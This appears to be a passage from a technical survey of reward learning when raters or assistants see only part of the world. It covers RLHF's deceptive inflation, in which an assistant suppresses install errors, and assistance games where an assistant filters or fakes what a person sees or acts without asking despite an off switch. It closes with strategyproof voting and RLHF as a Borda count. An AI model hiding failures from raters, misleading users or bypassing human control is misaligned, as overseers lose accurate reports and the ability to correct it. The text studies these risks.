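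A log that mentions only the drivers now has two explanations. The assistant may have stopped after the drivers, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of −4 − r. If p_H is the probability she gives to a hidden failure, she values this log at 1 − p_H(5 + r). A visible failure has a return of −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it whenever

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

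With r = 1, the threshold is 83%. A rater who thinks it as likely as not that the assistant is hiding a failure is still not suspicious enough. These are the averages for that rater when CUDA has a 50% chance of installing correctly:

| Policy | True average return | How it looks to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Install CUDA with errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install CUDA with errors suppressed | 3.0 | 4.5 |
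| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Training produces suppression, which is deceptive inflation. The threshold falls as r rises, so a rater who strongly dislikes hidden failures can discourage them with less suspicion. With r = 5, any suspicion above 50% is enough.

Making the rater more suspicious doesn't always fix the problem, though. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing correctly. The assistant should then stop after the drivers, for a reward of 1, since attempting CUDA with errors visible gives an average reward of −2.5. But if the rater is 90% sure that a log mentioning only the drivers hides a failure, she estimates the reward for stopping at −4.4. Training therefore leads to overjustification, in which the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, with errors visible, so that the rater won't suspect it of hiding a failure.

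When the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, standard RLHF doesn't learn the right policy, however suspicious the rater is. Trying with errors suppressed always looks better to the rater than stopping, because a failed installation leaves the same log as stopping, and only trying can produce a visible success.

### Taking credit for silence

In the next example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work, with a command that reports only errors, so no output is normally a good sign. Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5 more and a failure 1 less. The assistant can also ask for a verbose log, which proves that the installation worked but reduces the value of a success by r because the rater doesn't want to read it.

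With r = 1 and a 50% chance of success, the quiet installation is best. It averages 2 more than stopping, while the verbose one averages 1.5 more. But if the rater is 90% confident that a silent log means success, stopping looks worth 4.5 to her, so the trained assistant does nothing and gets credit for a NumPy installation it never attempted. This is both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Compared with the quiet installation, the average overestimate rises from 0 to 4.5 and the average underestimate falls from 0.25 to 0. If she is only 10% confident, stopping looks worth 0.5 and the assistant uses verbose logs instead, as it does whenever her confidence is below 30%. The quiet installation never looks best to the rater, whatever her confidence, because stopping leaves the same log as a quiet success and carries no risk of a visible failure.

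Lang and colleagues checked these calculations by training policies on the choices of simulated raters, varying the raters' beliefs and the penalties. In the CUDA example, the behaviour changed exactly where the formula predicts. The NumPy results had four exceptions, in which the assistant used verbose logging when it should have stopped.

An assistant may even hide problems it did not cause. In another of their examples, a task sometimes starts in a bad state by chance. The assistant could take a useful intermediate step and earn extra reward, but the longer record would show that the task started badly. If it skips the step, the record looks the same as one from a task that started well. When the start is bad enough, standard RLHF selects the policy that skips the step. When the task starts well, the assistant may instead give up reward to make the good start visible.

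The rater can't always solve this by changing how she rates. Suppose action a always leaves one log and action b always leaves another. Action c, the most valuable, usually leaves the same log as b but occasionally goes wrong and leaves the same log as a. If she scores b's log above a's, training picks b, because c sometimes leaves the lower-scored log. If she scores b's log below a's, training picks a. She can't make training prefer c, even by misreporting.

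### A rater who knows the policy

One reply is that raters would learn how the assistant behaves and stop being fooled. Suppose the rater in the CUDA example knew that the assistant always suppresses errors. When the log mentioned only the drivers, she would be certain that the assistant had hidden a failure and would score the log at −5. With a 50% chance of success, suppression would then score 3.0 on average, which is its true value, and installing with errors visible would score higher.

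Lang and colleagues prove that if the rater knows the policy exactly, knows how the environment works and applies Bayes' rule correctly, then J_obs equals J for every policy. She may still misjudge individual cases, but her overestimates and underestimates cancel out on average. She could even calculate the policy's average return without reading the logs, using only what she already knew.

They call this unrealistic, and it is, because a language model's policy depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read as a description of its behaviour. Training also keeps changing the policy, so a rater with accurate beliefs about last week's assistant may be wrong about this week's. And if someone could calculate the average return of any policy, a developer could use those calculations directly instead of asking a rater to compare logs.

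A weaker version of the reply is more plausible, namely that raters might learn roughly how often assistants hide things. That would help in some cases, but the CUDA example shows that a rater's high general level of distrust can also cause harm.

### Telling the learner what the rater believes

Standard RLHF goes wrong partly because it assumes that the rater sees everything. A learner that knew the rater's belief B could use the correct formula for her choices and try to infer G from them. Lang and colleagues tested this on four versions of the two examples, all with r = 1. They fitted rewards to a simulated rater's choice probabilities for 28 pairs of sequences, once with the standard formula and once with the formula that includes B, and then computed the best policy for the fitted rewards. They repeated each training run ten times and got the same policy every time.

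| Example | Chance of success | Rater's belief | Truly best policy | Standard RLHF | RLHF with B built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Install, errors visible | Install, errors suppressed | Install, errors suppressed |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Stop | Install, errors visible | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust in silence | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
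| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust in silence | Install quietly | Install, verbose log | Install quietly |

Modelling the rater's view gave the best policy in three of four cases, while standard RLHF never did. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the CUDA example to luck, because their theory predicts that the ratings there cannot determine what the rater wants. The learner also knew the simulated rater's beliefs exactly, which no real developer does.

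### What the ratings cannot settle

B is a matrix with a row for each possible log and a column for each sequence of events. Each row holds the probabilities that the rater assigns to the sequences after reading that log. All we can learn about G from her choices is B·G, the expected return of every log, up to a constant.

Suppose a change G′ to the returns satisfies B·G′ = 0, so that for every log the gains and losses cancel out under her beliefs. She would then give the same ratings if her returns were G + G′. These changes form the kernel of B, written ker B. Some of them are impossible because the return of a sequence is the sum of the rewards for its states, possibly with later rewards discounted, and not every list of returns can arise this way. If Γ is the matrix that turns state rewards into returns, the possible lists form the image of Γ, written im Γ.

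The ambiguity theorem of Lang and colleagues combines these two facts. A return function G̃ fits all the rater's choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

for some constant c and some G′ that lies in both ker B and im Γ. They call this intersection the ambiguity. More data cannot reduce it, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of B.

Part of the matrix for the CUDA example shows the problem. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, since there were no errors to suppress. Suppose the rater considers the two equally likely:

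| | Success, errors visible | Success, errors suppressed | Visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log reports success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Log reports failure | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The true returns are 11, 11 and −4, so she values the two logs at 11 and −4. Subtracting 10 from the first return and adding 10 to the second gives 1, 21 and −4. The average for the success log is still 11, so her ratings don't change. But a learner that settled on these numbers would suppress errors, even with a perfect model of the rater. With a 50% chance of success and a return of −5 for a hidden failure, suppression would average 8, against −1.5 for leaving errors visible.

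This is worse than the ambiguity from shaping, where different reward functions recommend the same behaviour in the same environment, because here they recommend different behaviour. Lang and colleagues give a case in which standard RLHF finds the best policy while some of the return functions that fit the ratings lead to a worse one. A learner that knows B therefore still needs a rule for choosing among the candidates, such as acting cautiously when they disagree. Lang and colleagues leave the design of such a rule to future work.

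### When the ambiguity disappears

Noise alone doesn't necessarily cause ambiguity. Suppose two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the rater gets a signal that points to the wrong one a third of the time. If she considers them equally likely beforehand and reasons correctly, she values the signal for the first outcome at ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0 and the signal for the second at ⅓ × (−1) + ⅔ × 2 = 1. The learner can solve these two equations for the two unknown outcome values. Lang and colleagues show that this works even if the learner doesn't know which signal she received, provided it knows the odds.

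When different sequences of events always leave the same log, there are fewer logs than sequences, so ker B contains nonzero elements and B alone cannot determine every return separately. The returns can then be determined only if none of these elements lies in im Γ.

It does in the NumPy example. Stopping after Python and a quiet success leave the same log, so the learner needs to separate them. It can work out the value of stopping from other ratings. Comparing a failed NumPy installation after Python with one before Python shows what Python is worth, and adding that to the value of doing nothing gives the value of stopping after Python. If the rater believes there is a 90% chance that a silent log means success, and values that log at 4.5 more than stopping, a quiet success must be worth 4.5 ÷ 0.9 = 5 more than stopping. This depends on the model's assumption that Python is worth the same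 whether NumPy fails or is never attempted. The inference would be wrong for a user who wants Python only to run NumPy, unless the list of states distinguished those two cases.

Timing can also help. In another example, two hidden states look identical to the rater but tend to last for different lengths of time before she sees something informative. Her ratings of short and long gaps are then enough to separate the two states' values.

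Nobody knows a person's beliefs exactly, so Lang and colleagues also prove a robustness theorem. It assumes that the ambiguity is zero and that the learner uses a slightly wrong matrix, which differs from B by at most a small amount ρ. The error in the inferred returns is then at most

ρ × ‖G‖ × Q

where ‖G‖ is the overall size of the true returns and Q depends on B and Γ. As ρ shrinks to zero, so does the error, and the loss from following the resulting policy shrinks with it.

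Q can be large when the ratings only just determine the returns. Suppose the rater in the NumPy example has 80% trust in silence and the learner assumes 90%. She values the silent log at 4, so the learner infers that a quiet success is worth 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4, when it is really worth 5. A verbose success is worth 4, so the learner still chooses the quiet installation. Now suppose she has 10% trust and the learner assumes 20%, which is again an error of ten percentage points. She values the log at 0.5 and the learner infers 2.5, so it chooses verbose logs and the overjustification recurs. A developer relying on the theorem would need to know how accurate the belief model is and how sensitive the inferred returns are to errors in it.

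### Beliefs about features

The matrix B would be impossibly large for real work. A coding session can go in more ways than anyone could list, and no rater assigns a probability to each of them. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that people judge work by its features. For each sequence s, λ_f(s) is how strongly feature f is really present, and for each observation o, ε_f(o) is how strongly the rater believes it is present. If R_f is how much she values the feature, then

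true return of s = Σ_f λ_f(s) R_f

rating of o = Σ_f ε_f(o) R_f

An early experiment illustrates the idea. Evaluators watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball, so they rewarded the robot. A standard learner infers that people like a hand in front of a ball. A learner that accounts for the evaluators' belief that they saw a grasp can attribute the reward to grasping and train the robot to grasp the ball.

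This method can work even if the rater is wrong every time, as long as the learner knows what she believes and her beliefs vary enough. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if her ratings leave no ambiguity about the returns. This holds if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that she believes in at some point. If she never believes that the assistant has deleted her files, her ratings contain no information about how bad that would be, and the model may be incomplete if it can happen. Showing her simulated cases could fill the gap, since the observations in the theory don't have to come from real work. Prior knowledge about her values can also help, for example that she doesn't care which of two symmetrical positions the robot ends up in.

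Features make the problem smaller, but the developer still has to know which features the rater uses and what she believes about them. Lang and Forré show that, roughly, a complete model with different features can replace the true one if a linear translation connects its features to hers and agrees with her beliefs about what she observes. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, though their work is entirely theoretical. A model built this way may well contain most of the concepts that people use, but it is less clear whether it also captures a particular rater's mistakes.

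The main results also rely on the simplifying assumption that the rater can give each observation an exact numerical score. Lang and Forré treat pairwise choices separately, for a special case.

### Errors in the learner's own model

Sometimes it is the learner that cannot see the state. For instance, a chatbot sees a user's words but must estimate her goals and mood. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that estimates hidden states with an approximate POMDP model. Errors in the model cause errors in the learner's beliefs about the state, which lead it to misjudge what the rater was comparing and therefore distort the rewards it infers.

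With N independent comparisons and an average belief error of at most ε, their bound on the error in the rewards has roughly the form

C₁ / √N + C₂ √ε

C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem. The first term comes from having a limited sample of preferences. The second combines the effect of mistaken beliefs with a small bias that keeps the estimate stable. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first term. Once N is on the order of 1/ε, the first term is no longer clearly the larger, and a developer might do better to spend money on the model of hidden states. Halving the second term requires cutting the belief error to about a quarter. The two terms together give an upper limit, so the actual error could be much smaller.

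A filter that updates its beliefs with a slightly wrong model makes a fresh mistake at every step, and these mistakes can build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay under control if

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

Here κ_P measures how much the possible next states overlap when the same action is taken from two different states, and κ_Φ measures how much the observations from two different states overlap. Both run from 0 to 1. When κ_P is high, the current state soon depends little on earlier states, so old errors in the beliefs stop mattering. If κ_Φ is 0.5, κ_P has to exceed 0.6, which is demanding. A computer terminal would usually fail this condition, because files stay deleted and packages stay installed, so two different states can have no possible next states in common. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that it may be too strict for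 nearly deterministic worlds. The constants in their bound also grow exponentially with the length of the sequences people compare.

Their result does not help with the rater in the CUDA example. They assume that preferences follow the beliefs a correct model would give, so the labels are sound and only the learner's interpretation can be wrong. A misled rater would add an error that their bound does not include. Their experiments use synthetic data, so they do not test the assumption on people.

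### Fuller views and questions to the assistant

The most direct remedy is to let the rater see more. Full views are expensive, so Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few of them with many cheaper partial ones. The matrix for the CUDA example suggests which full views would help. If the rater could see the exact command behind some successful installations, the matrix would gain a row that assigns probability 1 to success with errors visible. This would remove the ambiguity, because the learner could no longer raise one of the two returns and lower the other without changing a rating. A full view of a failed installation would not help separate the two kinds of success.

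This works only if the learner treats the two kinds of rating differently. Standard RLHF would mix them together, and the ratings based on partial views would still reward errors the rater couldn't see. The rater also has to understand the full view. If she is given a log of several thousand lines, she may still miss errors because she doesn't have time to read it all.

Lang and colleagues also suggest letting the rater ask the assistant about things that matter to her, such as whether an installation failed. Honest answers would correct her beliefs, so the developer would have less need to model them. But getting such answers would require finding out what the assistant itself represents as true and translating it into terms she understands, which Lang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. Training the assistant on ratings of its answers wouldn't solve it, because a rater who can't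 tell whether the installation failed also can't tell whether the assistant's answer about it is true. The training would again reward whatever looks good to her.

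## Theory: assistants that change what a person can see

Standard RLHF trains an assistant on a person's ratings, so it can reward the assistant for hiding its errors, which is how deceptive inflation arises. Even an assistant that has exactly the person's goals, rather than the goal of getting high ratings, may do best by deleting part of what she would have seen or by showing her something false.

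### Games with a shared reward

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the case where both players see everything else. An earlier model treated the person as part of the environment, but here she is a player, which gives her a reason to teach the assistant the reward function.

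In their example, a person makes two office supplies while a robot watches. The robot then works alone and can make either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot will make 90 more staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, it will make 50 of each, worth 50. She should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. She should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

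This is technically a misreport, because she chooses the paperclip for its effect on the robot, but it is a helpful one. Nobody had to program either player to teach or learn.

The robot needs to expect the person to teach it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot building one of two shapes from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. One shape needs the next block at the side, while the other, an L, can take it at the side or on top. The person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 75% sure that she wants the L. If the robot assumes she is only working efficiently, a block at the side is weak evidence, because someone building an L would put it there half the time. The robot's belief that she wants the first shape rises from 25% to only 40%, so it finishes the L. A block on top would also lead to an L, so she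 can't prevent the wrong result in that turn.

A robot that expects her to teach will interpret the side block correctly, since someone who wanted an L would have shown that by building upwards. Critics have worried that such robots depend too heavily on people meaning to teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that these robots respond more to people's cues whether or not people mean to teach, which gives people more control.

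### What counts as interference

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, extend the model to players who each see only part of the world. They look for the optimal pair of policies, the pair with the highest expected total reward.

Their definition of interference uses an ordering of signals that goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is at least as informative as another if someone who had only the first could produce the second from it, possibly using randomness, without knowing anything more about the world. For example, anyone with a full bank statement can black out some of its lines. Nobody can reverse the process, so the full statement is strictly more informative. Some pairs of signals, such as a thermometer reading and a barometer reading, have no order because neither can be produced from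 the other.

An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but a strictly more informative signal for the person. The definition excludes cases where informing her would have changed the effect on the world or the immediate reward.

The best assistant often shows the person more. In one example, the assistant installs CUDA on a machine with logging switched off, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation has succeeded, and averages 0.5. The optimal assistant therefore switches on logging, including for errors. Emmons and colleagues prove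 that if the person can work out from her own observations everything the assistant has observed, then there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant doesn't interfere with what she observes.

### Hiding lines to pass on knowledge

Now suppose the assistant does know something she doesn't. Ten versions of CUDA exist, and she asks her computer to list the available ones. Some of these won't work with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove lines from the list. She then installs a version from the list and gets 1 if it works and 0 otherwise.

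The assistant's best policy is to remove every incompatible version from the list. If one of four available versions works, a random pick from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time, while a pick from the filtered list always succeeds. Every optimal pair of policies in this game involves interference. The person doesn't need to know that the list was filtered, because she can treat it as complete and choose anything on it.

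This is consistent with the standard theorem that information never has negative value to a single decision-maker, who can always ignore it, if we compare whole policies. A single deletion destroys information. But if the assistant always deletes exactly the incompatible versions, the remaining list contains information about compatibility that the full list lacks. Neither list can be produced from the other, so the policy as a whole does not interfere.

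Emmons and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies always avoids interference at this level. Roughly, if a more informative policy had the same effects on the world, the assistant could switch to it, and the person could discard the extra information and act as before. Such switches might continue forever. They rule this out by choosing, among the optimal policies at each step, one that leaves the least uncertainty about the state.

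The result permits an assistant to interfere with individual observations. Suppose a display shows a random number below zero when it's cold outside and a random number above zero when it's warm. An assistant could replace each number with its own estimate of the temperature. Each replacement is interference when considered alone, but under the policy as a whole the person learns more about the weather than she would from the original display.

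If the assistant can send the person everything it has observed, there is some optimal pair of policies in which the assistant never interferes, even with single actions. In the CUDA example, it could write "incompatible" next to the relevant lines, and most real software would allow that. But Emmons and colleagues expect the incentive to interfere to remain in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. Readers already accept a lot of filtering in the coding assistants' thin summaries.

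### Faking a choice to learn a preference

The next example is more troubling, because the assistant shows the person something untrue. She is choosing between two computers on a cluster, and cares a lot about whether a machine is built around graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs). She also has a mild preference between two brands of CPU. The assistant knows neither preference, but must later choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

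Today both machines are CPU machines. If she sees this, she picks her favourite brand and gets 1. The assistant learns nothing about GPUs, so it has to guess later, when the right choice is worth 10. If her possible preferences are equally likely, the expected total is 1 + 5 = 6. The assistant can instead make one machine look like a GPU machine. Her choice then reveals the preference the assistant needs later. She gets the brand she likes only half the time, but the assistant chooses correctly later, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

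This is interference by both definitions. Emmons and colleagues show that an honest alternative does equally well, in which she picks the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whatever the brands. But she and the assistant would need to have agreed on this code beforehand, and she would have to ignore the brands in front of her, which Emmons and colleagues find implausible. Someone who takes the best immediate option sends no such signal.

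Letting the person communicate with the assistant removes its incentive to fake the choice, and letting them communicate in both directions also removes its incentive to filter lists. Emmons and colleagues doubt that an assistant with many decisions to make can keep asking, but here a single question would be enough. With an honest answer, the expected total would be 11 minus a penalty for bothering her with the question, so asking beats faking whenever that penalty is below 0.5. The case for faking therefore depends on questions bothering her, and the model includes no penalty for her finding out that the screen was wrong.

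### Withholding detail from someone who makes mistakes

Interference can also help when neither player has private information. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings for a command. One is worth 0, and the other is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, with the exact values, or a short summary that identifies only the better setting. A perfect reasoner would choose correctly with either.

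But suppose she follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. With the summary, she sees an average difference of 4 between the settings and picks the better one 98.2% of the time, for an expected reward of 3.93. With the manual, she almost always picks the better setting when the difference is 7, but picks the worse one 27% of the time when the difference is 1. Her expected reward falls to 3.86, so the assistant should withhold the manual.

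Emmons and colleagues explain that the manual is longer and easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include length. The result depends entirely on the formula's assumption that people are careless when little is at stake, and the gain is under 2%. With β = 0.5, the manual does better, 3.71 to 3.52. Oddly, the assistant should therefore withhold detail from the more reliable person. This applies only to information about how much better the best option is. If the manual also helped her find the best option, a sufficiently reliable person should see it. Real readers may well do better with short summaries, but this example is poor evidence for that.

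### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a game with five products. Each product has two scores, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees only the first score of each product, and the assistant sees the second score of some or all of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, choosing those with the lowest second scores and counting any score it can't see as 0.5. The person then picks from the rest. Hiding products gives her some of the assistant's information about the second scores, but it can also keep her from picking a product with a high first score.

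The averages are easy to calculate for a person who always picks the best visible first score, and for one who picks at random:

| Products hidden | Careful person, assistant sees no scores | Careful person, assistant sees all second scores | Random picker, assistant sees all second scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
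| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

An informed assistant should hide two or three products from a careful person, but four from someone who picks at random, which amounts to making the choice itself. Between these extremes, simulations with 30,000 trials per setting show that the assistant has more reason to hide products when it knows more, and less reason when the person chooses well. No people took part, and it is unclear how far the pattern extends to other games.

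### The off switch

Partial observability also weakens an earlier, more reassuring result. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues consider a robot that can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the action is worth 10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and the robot can't observe which. Acting at once is worth 7 on average. If the robot proposes the action instead, she allows it only when it is good, which is worth 9 on average. A robot designed to maximize the value to her therefore has no reason to disable its off switch, as long as she chooses rationally.

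The result weakens if the person often makes mistakes. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also note that a robot with other ways to learn the person's preferences might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself.

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an assistant has code for deleting some files. The person knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows whether the code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

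| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best response is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She can then infer from being asked that the code is new. The best assistant sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and they share the same goal.

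An assistant can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows, which it can ensure by telling her everything it has observed. Partial improvements in what she knows may make it defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the average reward rises from 1 to 1.33, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking. Allowing the assistant one more possible message can also make it defer less, and in some games this changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking. Emmons's dissertation, *The Alignment Problem Under Partial Observability*, treats this result and observation interference as parts of the same problem.

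Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that bypasses a person only when this benefits her is still a concern, because the reward function in the model may not capture everything she wants. This concern seems important, since an off switch matters most when the assistant is wrong about the reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a finding by Carey that an assistant with mistaken prior beliefs about a person's values or rationality may resist correction even in the original framework. One response is to specify the assistant's utilities so that it accepts shutdown. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a small set of utilities that guarantees this in an adapted version of the game.

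### How far the assumptions hold

Emmons and colleagues use the term "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities. The filtered list leaves her unsure which versions exist, but she knows why lines are missing. Lang and colleagues needed the same assumption for their well-informed rater, and it is no more realistic here. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant filters the list may conclude that a version no longer exists and plan around that. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

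Optimal play is also extremely hard to compute. When only the reward is hidden, the problem reduces to a POMDP. When both sides have partial observations, it is NEXP-hard, so even checking a solution may take exponential time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for a simpler repeated game that guarantee, in the long run, about 63% of the reward the best fixed pair of policies would earn. No efficient method can guarantee more unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The guarantee also requires the person to follow a prescribed learning algorithm, which few people would do.

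Approximate methods can handle larger problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles a Minecraft building task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had around ten reward parameters or fewer. The incentives still matter when a problem is hard to solve, since an assistant may struggle to work out which software is compatible but can easily decide whether to delete a line afterwards.

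The assumption of a shared reward is the least secure. A real assistant pursues whatever its training rewarded, and a list shortened for the user's benefit may look just like one shortened to win her approval. With several users, there may be no single reward to share. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study a robot that watches several people choose options for themselves and then acts to maximise their total reward. Each person may gain by exaggerating what she likes to pull the robot towards her favourites, but exaggerating is less tempting because she has to choose worse options for herself to do it.

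## Theory: truthful reports without payments

Three colleagues share a coding assistant and have to agree on how detailed its reports should be. The scale starts at zero and has no upper limit, and their ideal settings are 1, 2 and 9. If the system averages their answers and everyone is honest, the setting is 4. The third colleague can get the 9 she wants by answering 24, because (1 + 2 + 24) ÷ 3 = 9. The others cannot prevent this, since even if they both answer 0, she can answer 27 and still get 9.

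Suppose the system uses the median, the middle answer. Honest answers give a setting of 2. If the third colleague answers 24 or 24,000, the median is still 2. She can move it only by answering below 2, which takes the setting further from her ideal of 9. The first colleague, who wants 1, can move it only by answering above 2, which takes it further from her ideal too. The second already has his ideal. The same reasoning works for any three ideals, so the median is strategyproof. Kleine Buening and colleagues trace this property to 1980 work by the economist Hervé Moulin.

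It holds only if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person likes a setting less the further it moves from her ideal in either direction. Suppose the third colleague likes 9 best but prefers 1 to 2, because she finds half-detailed reports worse than bare ones. She can then answer 0 instead of 9 to lower the median from 2 to 1.

Whether the median is a good compromise depends on how each person's loss grows with the distance between the setting and her ideal. If the loss equals the distance, the total is 8 for the median and 10 for the average. If the loss is the distance squared, the total is 50 for the median and 38 for the average. The median does worse in the second case because it ignores how far away the third colleague's ideal is, which is also why she can't gain by misreporting it.

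### The impossibility theorems

Most decisions don't lie on a single scale. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, Gibbard (1973) showed how little is possible when people may have any preferences. His theorem is about game forms, which give each player a set of possible actions and assign an outcome to every combination of actions. The actions can be rankings, star ratings, clicks or anything else.

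The theorem relies on two definitions, which Vlek writes out formally in *Allan Gibbard*. An action is dominant for a player if, whatever the others do, no other action gives her an outcome she prefers. A player is a dictator if, for every possible outcome, she has an action that produces it whatever the others do. Gibbard's theorem is that if a game form has at least three possible outcomes, and every player has a dominant action for every preference ordering she might have, then some player is a dictator.

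The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, applies this to voting. A voting rule takes a ranking of the options from each voter and picks one option. If the rule accepts every possible ranking, can pick at least three different options and is strategyproof, then the same voter's favourite among the options it can pick always wins. This follows from Gibbard's theorem because, under a strategyproof rule, an honest ranking is always a dominant action.

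Relaxing any of the theorem's assumptions can make a strategyproof rule without a dictator possible. With only two outcomes, majority voting is such a rule. The median works because single-peakedness excludes some preferences, such as liking 9 best, then 1, then 2. Payments also restrict preferences, since everyone would rather pay less. The theorem also requires honesty to be best whatever the others do, which is more than many designers need.

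Changing the ballot does not help, because the theorem covers every kind of action. Under approval voting, for example, each voter approves as many options as she likes, and the option with the most approvals wins. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should approve only A if the contest is between A and B, but should also approve B if it is between B and C. Both ballots are honest, but the better one depends on how others vote, so she has to guess what they will do. The theorem guarantees only that such situations exist, and they could still be rare or hard for a voter to recognise.

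Gibbard's first theorem also covers only rules that don't use chance. In *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, Gibbard (1977) allowed the rule to pick the winner by lottery. He proved that every strategyproof rule is a lottery over simple schemes, each of which either depends on only one voter or can produce only two fixed options. If the rule must also never pick an option when there is another that everyone prefers, it must be a random dictatorship, which draws a voter with odds set in advance and picks her favorite option. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the analysis from rankings to game forms in general.

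### RLHF as a Borda count

When raters disagree, standard RLHF still fits one reward model to their pooled comparisons, so it has to favour some raters over others, even if the developer never thought about how. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, showed that the reward model ranks answers by Borda count if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, the data are unlimited, and the model can represent any set of scores. An answer's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the others. In the original voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option she ranks below it.

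The Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people prefer one option to another. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and the company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 20. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 3.2, but users prefer it in only 20% of comparisons, so the trained chatbot leaves it out.

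An answer's Borda count is its average percentile, meaning the share of answers that a rater likes no better than this one, averaged over raters. A rater's least favorite answer gets the same percentile from her whether it would ruin her or is only slightly worse than the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that ignoring the strength of preferences can also be an advantage, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that no fixed method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone.

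The Borda count gives raters a reason to lie. Suppose three raters rank four answers A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. One of the two who prefer B then pretends that A is the worst answer and reports B, C, D, A:

| Answer | Points if all are honest | Points after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 11 |
| B | 12 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 1 |

B now wins. When comparing A with C and with D, she voted against A both times, though she thinks C and D are worse. Without those extra comparisons, she couldn't lie this way. If A and B were the only options, the most she could do for B would be to vote for it.

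Siththaranjan and colleagues take this incentive from the literature on voting and do not test whether raters act on it. To act on it, a rater would have to know which answers are close rivals. One rater among thousands also has little influence, though an organised group would have more. To learn how often people act on such incentives, researchers need records of real systems, such as school and hospital matching.

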